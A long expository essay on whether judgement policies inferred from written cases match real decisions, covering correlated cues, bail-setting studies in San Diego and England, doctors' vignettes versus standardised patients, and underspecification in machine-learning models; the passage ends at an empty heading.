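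Splitting up the correlation shows the effect of memory but not an exchange of weights. G is itself a correlation between two weighted sums of the same cues, so it follows the formula for policies A and B and rises with the correlation between the cues. A G of 0.96 could come from two nearly identical policies, or from two that have exchanged their weights among highly correlated cues.

Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers and found that G was lower where cues were correlated. It averaged 0.89 where the cues were uncorrelated, 0.78 where they were somewhat correlated and 0.76 where they were highly correlated. Tasks with correlated cues tended to have more cues, but the relation remained after the researchers allowed for that. This need not contradict the formula, which compares the same two policies on different sets of cases, because these were different people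 doing different tasks. Perhaps people learn the right weights less well when cues are correlated, since wrong weights then reduce their accuracy only a little.

A researcher can correct for the inflation by using the two sets of weights to calculate what G would be if the cues were uncorrelated. For A and B, that gives 0.47 instead of 0.96. But correlated cues make the weights harder to estimate. When two cues correlate 0.9, estimating each weight with the same precision takes about five times as many cases as it would if they were uncorrelated. McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, explains why with a map of judgements whose axes are the two cues. Along the diagonal where both cues rise together, every way of dividing the weight between them gives the same judgement, so cases there don't show how the weight is divided.

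### How many traits do livestock judges use?

Correlated cues can also make one policy look like two. Ruth Phelps studied this in expert pig judges for her doctoral research, which she and James Shanteau published in 1978. In one task, the judges rated hypothetical gilts (young breeding sows) from written statements about 11 traits, in a factorial design. In the other, they rated real gilts from photographs. The judges used 9 to 11 pieces of information for the hypothetical gilts but generally fewer than 3 for the photographed ones, according to her dissertation abstract, which is reproduced on Kansas State University's alumni page *Ruth Phelps, Ph.D*.

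Phelps concluded that the experts could combine many traits, and that correlations among the traits of real animals reduced the number an analysis would detect. The arithmetic of policy A supports her conclusion. When joints and pain are uncorrelated, pain accounts for about 6% of the stable variation in the doctor's ratings. When their correlation is 0.9, pain adds less than 1% to what joints account for. With a consistency of 0.76, a researcher who wanted an 80% chance of detecting that the doctor uses pain would need about 45 patients in the uncorrelated set and about 320 in the correlated one. With fewer than 320 in the correlated set, the researcher would probably report that the doctor uses both findings on paper but only one in the clinic.

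But the photographs differed from the written gilts in more than the correlations between traits. The written descriptions listed all 11 traits, and a judge who sees a trait listed may feel obliged to use it.

Kerkar and Howell (1984), in *The Effect of Information Display Format on Multiple-Cue Judgment*, show that presentation can alter a policy even when the cues are uncorrelated. They asked 48 students to rate applicants for a secretarial job on intelligence, motivation, skill and experience. Each student rated 100 applicants described in numbers and 100 described in bar graphs. The students gave less weight to intelligence and more to motivation and experience when they saw graphs. Experience had almost no influence when it appeared as a number. Unlike the numbers, the graphs also put the four scores on scales of equal length, which may have changed the weights.

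To test whether the correlations between traits or the photographs explain the livestock result, the judges could evaluate written descriptions of the photographed gilts, with the natural correlations left in. The correlations would be responsible if the judges again appeared to use fewer than three traits, and the photographs would be responsible if they appeared to use nine or more.

### Why a good fit can mislead

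Kerkar and Howell's equations explained 64% of the variation in the ratings with numbers and 69% with graphs, a difference that was not statistically significant. A researcher who looked only at the equations' fit would have missed the change in weights.

The policy whose predictions correlate most highly with the data may not be the right one. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, used two invented data sets to show that an incorrect model's predictions can correlate more highly with the data than the correct model's.

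Poor measurement can cause this. A doctor might rate patients entirely by their number of swollen joints. A nurse also counts the joints but makes mistakes, so the nurse's count correlates only 0.8 with the true number. Pain, which the nurse records accurately, correlates 0.9 with the true number. A researcher working from the nurse's records would find that pain predicts the doctor's ratings better than the nurse's joint count does, although the doctor ignores pain. If the nurse's mistakes are unrelated to pain, regression would give pain a weight of 0.67 and the joint count a weight of 0.32.

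Birnbaum recommends testing how the data deviate from a model's predictions instead of concentrating on overall fit. For a doctor who rates the same patients twice, the simplest deviation to study is the paper rating minus the clinic rating. If the policy hasn't changed, this difference should be unrelated to any of the findings. If the doctor has switched from A to B, it should follow a pattern:

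paper rating − clinic rating = 0.6 × (pain − joints) + error

Looking for this pattern requires far fewer patients than comparing correlations. When the findings correlate 0.9 and the doctor's consistency is 0.76, it takes about 70 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the switch, compared with nearly 2,000 when comparing correlations.

This test can wrongly suggest a change of policy, though, if the records are poor. On paper, the doctor with the careless nurse sees the nurse's count instead of the patient's joints. A doctor who went only by joints in both settings would appear to rely mostly on pain in the clinic and entirely on joints on paper. The two sets of ratings would differ because of the nurse's mistakes. Having two people examine each patient independently would show how large those mistakes are.

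### The same problem in machine learning

Machine learning developers normally test a model on examples held out from its training data. These examples contain the same correlations as the training examples, so they can't show which of two correlated features the model relies on. A larger test set from the same source doesn't help, because it only measures the model's score more precisely, and a model relying on either feature can achieve the same score.

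In 2019 Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model called BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details of their training, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. In that test, sentences that share many words usually do follow from each other, so counting shared words works nearly as well as understanding the grammar. The researchers then tried pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which share every word but don't follow from each other. On these pairs, the copies scored from 0% to 66%.

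Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed in 2020 that the problem was widespread, and called it underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but follow different rules. The researchers found it in systems for recognising objects, reading eye scans and processing medical records, among others. Eye-scan models that scored nearly the same on ordinary test images differed in how well they handled images from a type of camera absent from their training.

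Newer and larger models can have the same weakness. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied models trained on taxi journeys in New York. One model gave valid directions almost every time, but its accuracy fell to 67% when the researchers closed 1% of the streets. On ordinary journeys, a model that has learned which turns usually follow one another can do as well as one with an accurate map of the city, but detours can reveal the difference between them.

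### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct remedy is to use cases that break the correlation. Slovic (1968) did this in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, a study of two stockbrokers, by building descriptions of shares from combinations of 11 factors. The combinations let him measure how much each broker used each factor and whether the effect of one factor depended on the level of another, which it often did. An analyst with only real shares would have found this dependence harder to detect, because the combinations that reveal it may seldom occur.

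McClelland gives an example from university admissions, using scores on the American graduate entrance exam and undergraduate grades on a four-point scale. A committee will easily decide on an applicant with an exam score of 1400 and a grade average of 3.7, or one with 990 and 2.5. An applicant with 1450 and 2.85 will bring out the differences between the members. Because such applicants are rare, a representative set of cases makes the members' policies look more alike than they are.

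Statistically, the best applicants to ask about would have a perfect exam score and a grade average of zero, or the reverse. McClelland warns that experts dismiss such cases as absurd and answer them arbitrarily. He suggests adding a few plausible extreme cases to a representative set, then using the weights inferred from people's answers to calculate how closely they would agree on ordinary cases.

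Invented cases can reveal only the policy a doctor uses on paper. To learn which policy the doctor uses in the clinic, a researcher has to look for real patients whose findings conflict. If joints and pain correlate at 0.9, a clinic with 1,000 patients would have about 140 who are above average on one and below average on the other. Policies A and B agree on 91% of all the patients but on only 39% of these 140. The doctor also has to judge some of these patients twice, because many are close to the borderline and even an unchanged policy would produce some different decisions.

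If there are too few such patients, researchers can take a policy that was inferred from a doctor's paper cases and predicts the doctor's clinic ratings, and check whether another policy would have predicted those ratings just as well. The other policy could be a colleague's, or one that gives every finding equal weight.

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that equal weights can predict outcomes at least as well as weights fitted to people's judgements. One of their examples was the diagnostic task in *Man vs Model of Man*, where clinicians tried to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients using personality test scores. Equations fitted to the clinicians' judgements correlated 0.31 with the true diagnosis on average. Equations with random weights, constrained only to have the right signs, correlated 0.30, and equal weights 0.34. The success of the fitted equations therefore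 depended little on the clinicians' particular weights.

The next table shows the results of the rival test for a doctor who follows policy A both on paper and in the clinic. The doctor's clinic ratings have a consistency of 0.76, so even a perfect equation can't correlate with them more than √0.76, or 0.87.

| Correlation between joints and pain | Doctor's own paper policy (A) | Equal weights | Colleague's policy (B) |
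|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.60 | −0.03 |

*Correlation between each policy's predictions and the doctor's clinic ratings*

The doctor's own policy predicts the clinic ratings equally well in every row (0.87). But in the top row the rival policies do almost as well, so this figure is hardly any evidence that the doctor uses this policy rather than another. It is strong evidence in the other rows, where the rivals do much worse. The test is just as useful for bail decisions, where the cues also tend to be correlated.

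With several doctors, the researcher can use each doctor's paper policy to predict every doctor's clinic ratings. If there were ten doctors and their paper policies were unrelated to how they individually judged real patients, about one doctor's ratings would be best predicted by his or her own policy, by chance. If that happened for seven or eight doctors, the paper cases must have captured individual differences that were also present in how the doctors judged real patients.

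A failure on this test is harder to interpret. If ten doctors learned the same policy from the same teacher, each doctor's policy would predict the others' ratings well, even if all ten judged paper patients exactly as they judge real ones. The researcher can check for this by comparing the doctors' weights on cases with uncorrelated findings. If the weights differ there but each doctor's policy still predicts the others' clinic ratings, the clinic's patients are too alike in their pattern of findings to show which policy a doctor is using.

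## Do judges set bail in court as they do on written cases?

Bail is money or another guarantee that a defendant gives to stay out of jail until trial. In the felony court of San Diego in the 1970s, a judge set the amount after a short hearing in which the prosecutor asked for one sum and the defence lawyer usually asked for a lower one. *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts* (Ebbesen and Konecni, 1975) reports two studies of these decisions, the first using written cases and the second observing hearings. On the written cases, the judges gave the most weight to how settled the defendant was in the area, but in court they set bail almost entirely in line with the prosecutor's request.

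### The written cases

A student told 22 judges he was doing a survey for a social psychology class, and 18 agreed to take part. Each judge received eight case records and wrote down the bail he would actually set. The judges believed the cases came from the San Diego court archives, but the researchers had made them up. The defendant was always an unmarried white man in his early twenties who pleaded not guilty to a robbery of goods worth about $900. To make the records look genuine, the researchers varied small details, such as whether he was accused of taking television sets from an appliance store or tyres from a gas station.

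Four details varied across the written cases. A defendant with strong local ties had lived in San Diego for four to six years, worked there and had family nearby. One with weak ties had arrived a month or two earlier, was unemployed and had family in northern California. Defendants either had no criminal record or had a previous felony and were on probation. The prosecutor asked for bail of about $1,600, $2,250 or $6,250, and the defence lawyer asked for $0, about $550 or about $1,100.

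These cues make 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. The 18 judges decided eight cases each, which gave 144 decisions, or four for each combination. Eight cases are too few to estimate any one judge's policy, so the results describe the average policy of the group.

Ebbesen and Konecni tested each cue with an F ratio, which compares the variation in decisions associated with the cue with the variation among decisions on identical cases. A cue with no effect has an F of about 1. F was 22.4 for local ties, 7.1 for the prosecutor's request, 5.9 for prior record and below 1 for the defence lawyer's request. A New York bail scheme promoted by the Vera Foundation also relied on local ties, on the reasoning that people with homes and jobs in the area were likely to return for trial. From the written cases alone, the researchers would have concluded that San Diego's judges followed the same approach.

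The study also tested information integration theory, the psychologist Norman Anderson's account of how people combine pieces of information. In much of his work, people's judgements behaved like weighted averages. If the judges had simply added money for weak ties or a bad record to the prosecutor's figure, an extra $1,000 in the request would have raised bail by $1,000, but it raised bail by only about $220. The judges' average of $2,279 also lay between the prosecutors' and defence lawyers' requests. Ebbesen and Konecni thought this pattern favoured averaging but acknowledged that it wasn't proof. A sum in which the prosecutor's request has a weight of 0.22 would fit as well.

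### The same court, observed

Five of the 18 judges presided over bail hearings during the second study. Observers noted the bail set, the sums both lawyers requested, and what the judge heard about the crime and the defendant's record and local ties. To check the method, two observers recorded 23 hearings independently, and their records were identical.

The analysis covered 106 hearings. An equation with five cues (the four from the written cases plus the severity of the crime) explained 79.9% of the variation in bail. The prosecutor's request had by far the largest effect, followed by the defence lawyer's. Once the equation included both requests, none of the other cues significantly improved its predictions.

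Four of the hearings were for murder, and prosecutors in these asked for $81,250 on average, compared with $2,820 in the other 102. A few bail amounts of this size can dominate a regression. Without the murders, the same kind of equation explained 94.3% of the variation. The severity of the crime made a small contribution of its own, but prior record and local ties still did not.

The larger set of hearings covered a much wider range of cases than the written study, where every defendant faced a robbery charge and the prosecutor never asked for more than $7,500. The researchers therefore selected the 63 hearings that matched the written cases on both lawyers' requests, prior record and local ties. The following table shows how much each cue changed the average bail, calculated from their published figures.

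| Change in the case | Written cases | Matched hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Weak local ties instead of strong | +$1,140 | +$515 |
| Previous felony instead of no record | +$590 | −$40 |
| Prosecutor asks for about $6,250 instead of $1,600 | +$1,000 | +$2,280 |

For each extra dollar the prosecutor requested, bail rose by about 22 cents in the written cases and 49 cents in court. Ebbesen and Konecni conclude that local ties and prior record had virtually no effect in the matched hearings. The estimate for prior record supports this, but the estimated effect of local ties was nearly half as large as in the written cases and in the same direction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (F = 3.66). The margin of error is roughly $540 either way, so the true effect could be zero or almost as large as in the written cases.

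A significant effect in one study and a non-significant effect in another don't prove that the two effects differ. By a rough calculation, the difference between paper and court is well beyond chance for the prosecutor's request but only borderline for local ties and prior record. That calculation treats the decisions as independent, although 18 judges made the paper decisions and only five made the court decisions. On the other hand, local ties added practically nothing to the predictions for the 102 hearings without a murder. There is good evidence that prosecutors' requests counted for more in court than on paper, but weaker evidence that judges in court ignored local ties.

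The two sets of cases also still differed in several ways after matching. The real defendants faced various charges, although adding severity to the equation did not improve its predictions for these 63 hearings. The judges listened to arguments in court instead of reading a page. In about 35% of the hearings observed, some major piece of information never came up, whereas the written cases always supplied all four cues. Thirteen of the judges who answered on paper were never observed in court, and the researchers did not report the five observed judges' written answers separately, so part of the difference in results may come from differences between judges.

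### Was it the range of the cases?

The written cases covered only a limited range of defence requests, which can make their results misleading. The defence lawyer's request never exceeded $1,200 in them and had no effect on bail. In court, where it went as high as $25,000, it did affect bail, though not significantly in the 63 matched hearings, where requests were as low as in the written cases. Ebbesen and Konecni suggest that judges ignore low defence requests because they expect them, but pay attention when a defence lawyer concedes a high figure. If so, the written cases correctly showed how judges treat low requests, but it would be wrong to assume that judges treat high ones the same way.

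Prosecutors' requests had about twice the effect in court as in the written cases, even in matched hearings where the requests covered the same range. Requests in court ran as high as $100,000, and that wider range would make them account for more of the variation in bail, but it cannot explain the larger effect in the matched hearings.

### Were the judges following the prosecutor?

Observers in a courtroom can't separate the effect of the prosecutor's request from the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. The San Diego judges also had a file containing a bail recommendation from the probation department. Ebbesen and Konecni left this recommendation out of their analysis because people rarely mentioned it in open court. When they did, it was identical to the prosecutor's request. A judge who always followed the probation department and ignored the prosecutor could therefore have produced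 much the same results. The written cases contained no probation recommendation, so this judge would have had to decide them on some other basis.

Prosecutors may also have adapted to the judges. A prosecutor who appears before the same five judges learns what each tends to grant, and has little reason to keep asking for much more. Requests and bail would then agree closely even if each judge decided independently of the request. This could bias the estimate from the hearings of how much a request influences a judge, but not the estimate from the written study, where the researchers chose the requests.

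Correlated cues also weaken the paper's claim about local ties. In four of the five types of crime where a comparison was possible, prosecutors asked for more bail when the defendant had strong or moderate ties than when he had weak ones. Ebbesen and Konecni conclude that the judges, by following prosecutors, did the opposite of what the New York scheme recommended. But only 22 of the 106 defendants had weak ties, and only 12 of those were accused of those four types of crime. The other ten were accused of victimless crimes, such as possessing drugs, for which prosecutors asked for an average of $1,100 when ties were weak and $352 when they were strong. There were too few defendants with weak ties to show that strong ties harmed defendants.

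### Did the written cases look wrong?

In the hearings without a murder, prosecutors based their requests mainly on the severity of the crime. A judge who followed those requests therefore took account of severity indirectly, and severity itself explained little more once the equation included the requests. Following the prosecutor may be a sensible way to save time. In the written cases, however, the crime was always a similar robbery, so a judge could not infer its severity from a high request.

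The factorial design also produced combinations that some judges said would never occur in a real hearing. The prosecutor was as likely to demand $6,250 for a man with a job, a local family and no record as for an unemployed newcomer on probation. A judge who normally trusts prosecutors because their requests fit the facts has good reason to recheck the facts when a request seems odd. That judge would give more weight to local ties and prior record in the written cases than in court, while following the same policy in both.

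The hearings offer only limited support for this explanation. With murder cases excluded, prosecutors' requests had little overall relation to prior record or local ties, so judges must have been used to requests that did not reflect them. Judges may have objected to a few extreme combinations, but with four decisions for each combination, the study could not show whether those few produced much of the effect.

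### Did the judges want to look fair?

Ebbesen and Konecni suspected that the judges paid more attention to local ties than usual because a student was watching how they set bail. This explanation also fits the reduced weight on the prosecutor's request, since a judge who knows that outsiders will read the answers may not want to appear to be following the prosecutor.

The judges may have answered the written cases sincerely, rather than to impress anyone. In a later article, *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System* (1985), Ebbesen and Konecni review decisions on bail, sentencing and plea bargaining. They conclude that the people who make these decisions are often wrong about which policies they follow, and that the real policies are often simple. A judge who sincerely believes that local ties matter most may apply that belief to a written case but rely on the prosecutor in a busy courtroom.

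Researchers could have tested these explanations by giving the five judges written summaries of the 63 matched hearings, keeping the original combinations of facts. If the judges had still given most weight to ties, the strange combinations could not have been the reason. To find out whether the student influenced the judges, the researchers could have had a court official collect half of the answers. Neither San Diego study included these comparisons.

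### English magistrates

Magistrates make most bail decisions in England. Most are unpaid members of the public who sit in small groups called benches. They can release a defendant unconditionally, impose conditions such as a curfew, or remand the defendant in custody. The postal survey of 81 magistrates described in the first section comes from *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami and Ayton, 2001). Dhami's doctoral thesis (2001), which has the same title, describes that survey in more detail and adds a study of benches deciding real cases.

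The nine cues in the survey could be combined in 7,776 ways. Dhami chose 27 combinations in which the cues were uncorrelated and used them to infer each magistrate's policy. She then compared two kinds of rule. One, named after Benjamin Franklin, weights the cues, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold, so strong community ties can make up for a serious charge.

The other, the matching heuristic, allows no such compensation. It first checks whether the magistrate's most important cue has a value that points to a punitive decision, which here means conditions or custody. If it does, the heuristic predicts a punitive decision and ignores the remaining cues. Otherwise it checks the next cue, and so on up to a fixed number of cues. If none of them points to punishment, it predicts unconditional bail.

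The matching heuristic predicted magistrates' decisions better than the weighted rule, both on paper and in court. This is evidence that a simple rule describes decisions in both settings well, but the magistrates could have followed equally simple rules based on different cues. On paper, some relied on cues that the bail law mentions, such as the seriousness of the offence or community ties. Others relied on the defendant's personal characteristics or on cues connected with crime control, such as the police's bail decision and the prosecutor's request.

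Decisions by other people were much more prominent in the observed courts than in the written cases. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) reports that the benches in two courts relied on decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, which Dhami describes as "passing the buck". Some of the same cues therefore appeared in both settings, but the benches in court shared a reliance on earlier decisions, while the magistrates who answered by post varied more.

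Magistrates had little chance to defer to a previous bench in the written cases, because Dhami kept the number of earlier adjournments and bail applications the same in all of them. The written cases also included every cue, while information was often missing in court. While preparing the survey, Dhami timed 20 hearings in one session, and they lasted just over three minutes on average. Magistrates answering the survey at home could take longer, although they were told not to spend too much time on each case.

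The survey also recorded decisions by individual magistrates, while the courtroom study recorded decisions by benches. On the average written case, 31% of the magistrates disagreed with the most common decision. Their consistency on duplicate cases averaged 0.69, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but 12 of the 81 scored below 0.40. Even if a magistrate followed the same policy in both settings, a bench might decide differently because its other members disagreed.

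Dhami found few correlations among the cues presented in the English courts, so a high weight for the prosecutor's request is less likely than in San Diego to reflect the influence of some other recorded fact. The earlier decisions that the English benches followed were also not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases. A San Diego judge who followed the prosecutor at least took indirect account of the crime's severity, but the English benches apparently did not get even this much information about the case from the decisions they followed.

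The thesis also used written cases to test bail information schemes, which give courts more information about defendants. The extra information made magistrates more confident but didn't change their decisions. In a real court, it might also persuade the prosecutor to ask for something different, and magistrates who follow the prosecutor would then decide differently too. A study that gives the information only to magistrates would miss this effect.

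### How should researchers use simulated legal decisions?

Ebbesen and Konecni ended their 1975 paper by suggesting that simulations may be an inappropriate way to study bail. In *Social Psychology and the Law*, Konecni and Ebbesen (1982) argue that results from laboratory simulations of legal decisions are harder to generalise than results from research in real settings. In *Methodological Issues in Research on Legal Decision-Making*, Konecni and Ebbesen (1992) warn about the policy consequences of relying on simulations that nobody has checked against real decisions.

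Konecni and Ebbesen's example is jury selection in American death penalty cases. Courts exclude people whose opposition to the death penalty would prevent them from applying the law, and critics say that this produces juries more likely to convict. Konecni and Ebbesen thought the evidence for that claim was insufficient, and worried that people might accept weak or inconsistent results because they supported a position on capital punishment. They still saw a role for simulations within an approach centred on how the legal system makes its decisions.

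Anderson defended combining laboratory and field studies, and distinguished between generalising an outcome, such as the size of an effect, and generalising a process, such as the way people combine information. The process found in an experiment can generalise even when the outcome does not. By this standard, the San Diego simulation was a poor guide to how much weight judges gave each cue, but it might still have shown correctly that they averaged the information.

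The evidence that judges average cues with fixed weights is mixed. If they do, the effect of one cue should not depend on the level of another. Ebbesen and Konecni found no significant dependence of this kind in either the written cases or the 63 matched hearings. In the 102 hearings without a murder, however, the effect of the defence lawyer's request did depend on the prosecutor's request and on the severity of the crime. Adding these combinations of cues to the equation raised the variation it explained only from 94.3% to 95.6%. A simple weighted rule therefore approximated decisions in court well, although the weights estimated from the written cases did not fit them.

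The weight judges give each factor matters more to someone deciding whether to reform bail. A reformer who believed the answers to the written cases might train judges to assess local ties better. But if judges in court follow the prosecutor's request, changing how prosecutors decide what to request would probably have more effect.

Recent simulations are more realistic. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of real legal cases to judges, prosecutors, attorneys and members of the public to test for two biases. An order effect occurs when people reach a different judgement because the same evidence arrives in a different order. An evaluation bias occurs when people judge a piece of evidence more extremely after rating an opposing piece than after only reading that opposing piece. Both biases appeared in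 every group, and the researchers found no evidence that legal professionals were less prone to them.

This answers the objection that only students or other amateurs make such mistakes on paper, but it doesn't show how much the biases affect verdicts or bail. The San Diego judges were also professionals, and they believed their written cases were real. To find out whether order matters in court, researchers would need to compare hearings where similar evidence came up in different orders. They would also have to consider whether lawyers chose the order to suit the strength of their case.

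## Do answers to written cases predict what doctors do in practice?

The rheumatologists only had to give an opinion when they rated patients in the clinic and again on paper. In an ordinary consultation, a doctor also decides what to ask, what to examine, whether to order a test and what to prescribe, often with other people waiting. Jones, Gerrity and Earp asked in a 1990 review whether written cases predict this behaviour, but there was still little evidence years later. For *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009), Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2004 and found only four reports that compared clinicians' written answers with what they did for a standardised patient. The reports covered about 75 people: 25 Dutch general practitioners, 30 Canadian pharmacists and 20 American doctors who appear to be described in two of the reports.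 The search may have missed some studies because researchers have no common name for written cases.

Hrisos and colleagues also rejected the comparisons of averages and the correlations that most of these studies relied on. They preferred to count, for each action, how often clinicians' written answers matched what they did in practice. They judged the evidence inconclusive for clinicians' accounts of their own behaviour, including answers to written cases.

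The pharmacists' results show why single actions matter. Page and Fielding, who ran that study, sorted possible responses to a customer with a cold or pain into things a pharmacist must, should, should not and must not do. Hrisos and colleagues calculate that when pharmacists did something essential with the actor, they also did it on paper 97% of the time. But when they left out something essential with the actor, they left it out on paper only 33% of the time. Only 30% of the forbidden things they did with the actor appeared in their written answers.

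The figures are less extreme when broken down by complaint, with the written answers picking up between 20% and 70% of the actions that pharmacists took but should have avoided. Two of the actors' cases also had different complications from the written versions, which may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, the written cases missed too many mistakes to be a good way of finding them.

### Average scores in American clinics

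For *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2000) sent actors posing as patients, unannounced, to 20 doctors at two medical centres for American veterans. Each doctor saw eight actors, who presented one simple and one complex case of each of four conditions: low back pain, diabetes, chronic lung disease and coronary artery disease. The doctors recognised only about 3% of the actors. Several weeks later, the doctors answered written versions of exactly the same cases. The researchers scored the visits, the medical records of those visits and the written answers by the percentage of recommended steps, about 21 per case, that the doctor had completed.

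Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004), in *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, repeated the comparison with 116 doctors at four centres, two of them private. Some of these doctors saw actors, some answered written cases and some did both, so the averages don't all come from the same people.

Two related studies scored only preventive care, such as vaccination and advice on smoking. The first, *Measuring compliance with preventive care guidelines* (2000), covered 20 doctors. The second, *An Evaluation of Vignettes for Predicting Variation* (Dresselhaus, Peabody and colleagues, 2004), covered 71 doctors, who together saw 480 actors and answered 480 written cases.

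| Doctors and type of care | With an actor | On written cases | In medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 doctors, all care (2000) | 76.2% | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| 116 doctors, all care (2004) | 73% | 68% | 63% |
| 20 doctors, preventive care (2000) | 61.7% | 48.3% | 45.8% |
| 71 doctors, preventive care (2004) | 57% | 54% | 46% |

*Average share of recommended steps completed, by method of measurement*

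In every row, the doctors did more for the actor than they wrote down for the same case. Perhaps they do some things so routinely that they don't think to mention them. For preventive care the difference was 13 points in the first study and three in the second, so researchers can't correct a written score by adding a fixed amount. Dresselhaus and colleagues report that written answers scored at least as high as visits with actors for vaccines, vascular care and personal behaviour, so the shortfall must have been in the remaining category, cancer screening, and larger than three points there.

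Peabody and colleagues conclude that vignettes are a valid tool for measuring the quality of practice. Their evidence is good for the average of a group of doctors. But suppose the doctors who did both tasks had randomly swapped written answers with each other before handing them in. The average and range of scores would be the same, because the pile of answers would be the same. If doctors swapped only with colleagues at their own clinic, the differences between clinics would remain too. But the answers a doctor handed in would not be evidence of how that particular doctor treated patients.

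This matters a great deal to someone choosing individual doctors for retraining, but little to someone comparing clinics. In the second preventive care study, quality ranged from 40% to 67% across the four sites, and the written cases predicted those differences about as well as the actors did.

### Do individual doctors keep their rank?

The correlations between the pharmacists' written scores and their scores with the actors ranged from 0.26 to 0.68. Consistent exaggeration in the written answers wouldn't change how the pharmacists rank, although Hrisos and colleagues object that a correlation can't detect it. With correlations in that range, a researcher could use the written scores to identify some of the weaker pharmacists but would rank many others wrongly.

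Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991), in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, found no relation between how much Dutch doctors did in a test and how much they did in practice, although the test used actors instead of written cases. Actors first visited the doctors' surgeries incognito, complaining of headache, diarrhoea or a painful shoulder, or asking for a diabetes check-up. Five months later the doctors saw different actors with the same four problems at a medical school. This time they knew it was a test and had no time limit. The 34 doctors who did both took an average of 82 actions across the four patients in the test and 55 in their surgeries. The correlation between the doctors' two totals was −0.04.

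With only 34 doctors, the true correlation could be from about −0.37 to 0.30. Four patients are also too few to score a doctor reliably. If each total had a consistency of 0.5, correcting for the inconsistency would raise the upper limit to about 0.6. A moderate relation between test and practice is still possible, but the study provides no evidence of one.

Rethans and colleagues did find a correlation of 0.45 between test and practice when they divided the share of a doctor's actions that were essential by the length of the consultations. They conclude that a test can predict practice if it takes efficiency and time into account. But consultation length alone correlated 0.49, while the share of essential actions hardly correlated at all. The 0.45 may show little more than that doctors who are slow in the test are also slow in practice.

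None of these studies measured cue weights, or how much each feature of a patient affects the doctor's decision. A score for how much of the recommended care a doctor gave doesn't show which features prompted it. To measure cue weights, researchers would need to send a doctor two actors posing as patients who differ in one feature, such as a smoker and a non-smoker with the same cough, and give the same doctor both cases on paper.

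### The same total from different actions

For *Simulated patients in general practice* (1987), Rethans and van Boven had three actors visit 48 general practitioners and present with the symptoms of a urinary tract infection. Two months later, they mailed the doctors a written case of the same infection and asked how they would handle it in real practice. According to Hrisos and colleagues, the comparison included 25 doctors, who took an average of 10.04 actions with the actor and 9.88 on paper.

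The totals were almost identical, but on paper the doctors listed fewer of the steps that were obligatory under the Dutch standard and more of those that were superfluous. Goran and colleagues had also found that doctors ordered more investigations for a simulated case of urinary infection than for similar real patients.

An unnecessary test takes a second to write down, but ordering it in a clinic takes time and money. A doctor answering a written case may also forget to list a question they would automatically ask a patient.

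The later test at the medical school suggests that writing isn't the whole explanation. The doctors there dealt with actors in person, yet their superfluous actions across the four patients more than doubled, from 9 to 20, while their obligatory ones rose by about a third, from 37 to 49. Knowing they are being assessed, and having time to spare, may be enough to make doctors do more of everything. Hrisos and colleagues warn that checklists may add to the problem by prompting clinicians to select actions they would not have thought of themselves.

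### Knowing and doing in poorer health systems

In several low- and middle-income countries, doctors usually describe better care in hypothetical consultations than they give in real ones, which researchers call the know-do gap. The difference is much larger than in the American studies and in the opposite direction.

Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, studied 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, an Indian state with some of the country's poorest health care. Four in five had no medical degree of any kind. In one vignette, an interviewer described a two-year-old boy with diarrhoea and read out scripted answers to the practitioner's questions, while a second interviewer recorded them. The other vignette described a child with pneumonia. Each practitioner also had an unannounced visit from an actor playing a father who had left his sick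 child at home. The researchers randomly assigned practitioners to hear about either diarrhoea or pneumonia.

The right treatment for the diarrhoea was oral rehydration salts, a cheap powder that replaces lost fluid and minerals when mixed with water. In the vignette, 3.5% of practitioners prescribed the salts without unnecessary drugs and another 68.8% prescribed them with such drugs, so most knew that the child needed the salts. With the actor, nobody gave the correct treatment, and 71.9% prescribed potentially harmful treatments, compared with 20.9% in the vignette.

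The child's absence probably reduced the number of examinations, and about a quarter of the practitioners asked the father to bring the child back. But the absence doesn't readily explain why they prescribed harmful drugs so much more often than in the vignette, where they hadn't seen a child either.

The result was different for pneumonia. The practitioners gave the correct drugs in 8.8% of vignettes and to 13.0% of the actors, and were about equally likely to ask about rapid breathing in both settings. Practitioners with higher knowledge scores treated actors better for diarrhoea, but not for pneumonia. Vignettes may therefore predict the same practitioners' behaviour quite well for one illness but not for another.

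Studies of tuberculosis have found some of the largest gaps between how providers answer vignettes and what they do in practice. According to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, researchers in Delhi and China sent actors with classic symptoms to doctors and other providers, then gave the same providers the same case as a vignette weeks later. Providers used a chest X-ray or sputum test more often in the vignettes, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* reports that village and township doctors managed 81% of vignettes correctly, 45 percentage points more than with actors. They were also less likely to prescribe antibiotics in the vignettes.

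These results rule out ignorance as the main reason for poor care of such patients. They don't show whether the doctors respond to different cues in practice. One doctor might do less for every real patient but still do more for someone who has coughed for three weeks than for someone who has coughed for three days. In the regression equation, that doctor's starting level would have fallen while the weight on the cough's length stayed the same. Another doctor might ignore the cough and go by what the patient can afford. Both would propose a sputum test in the vignette but not order one for the actor, so researchers would need actors with different symptoms to tell the two doctors apart.

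### Watching doctors in Tanzania

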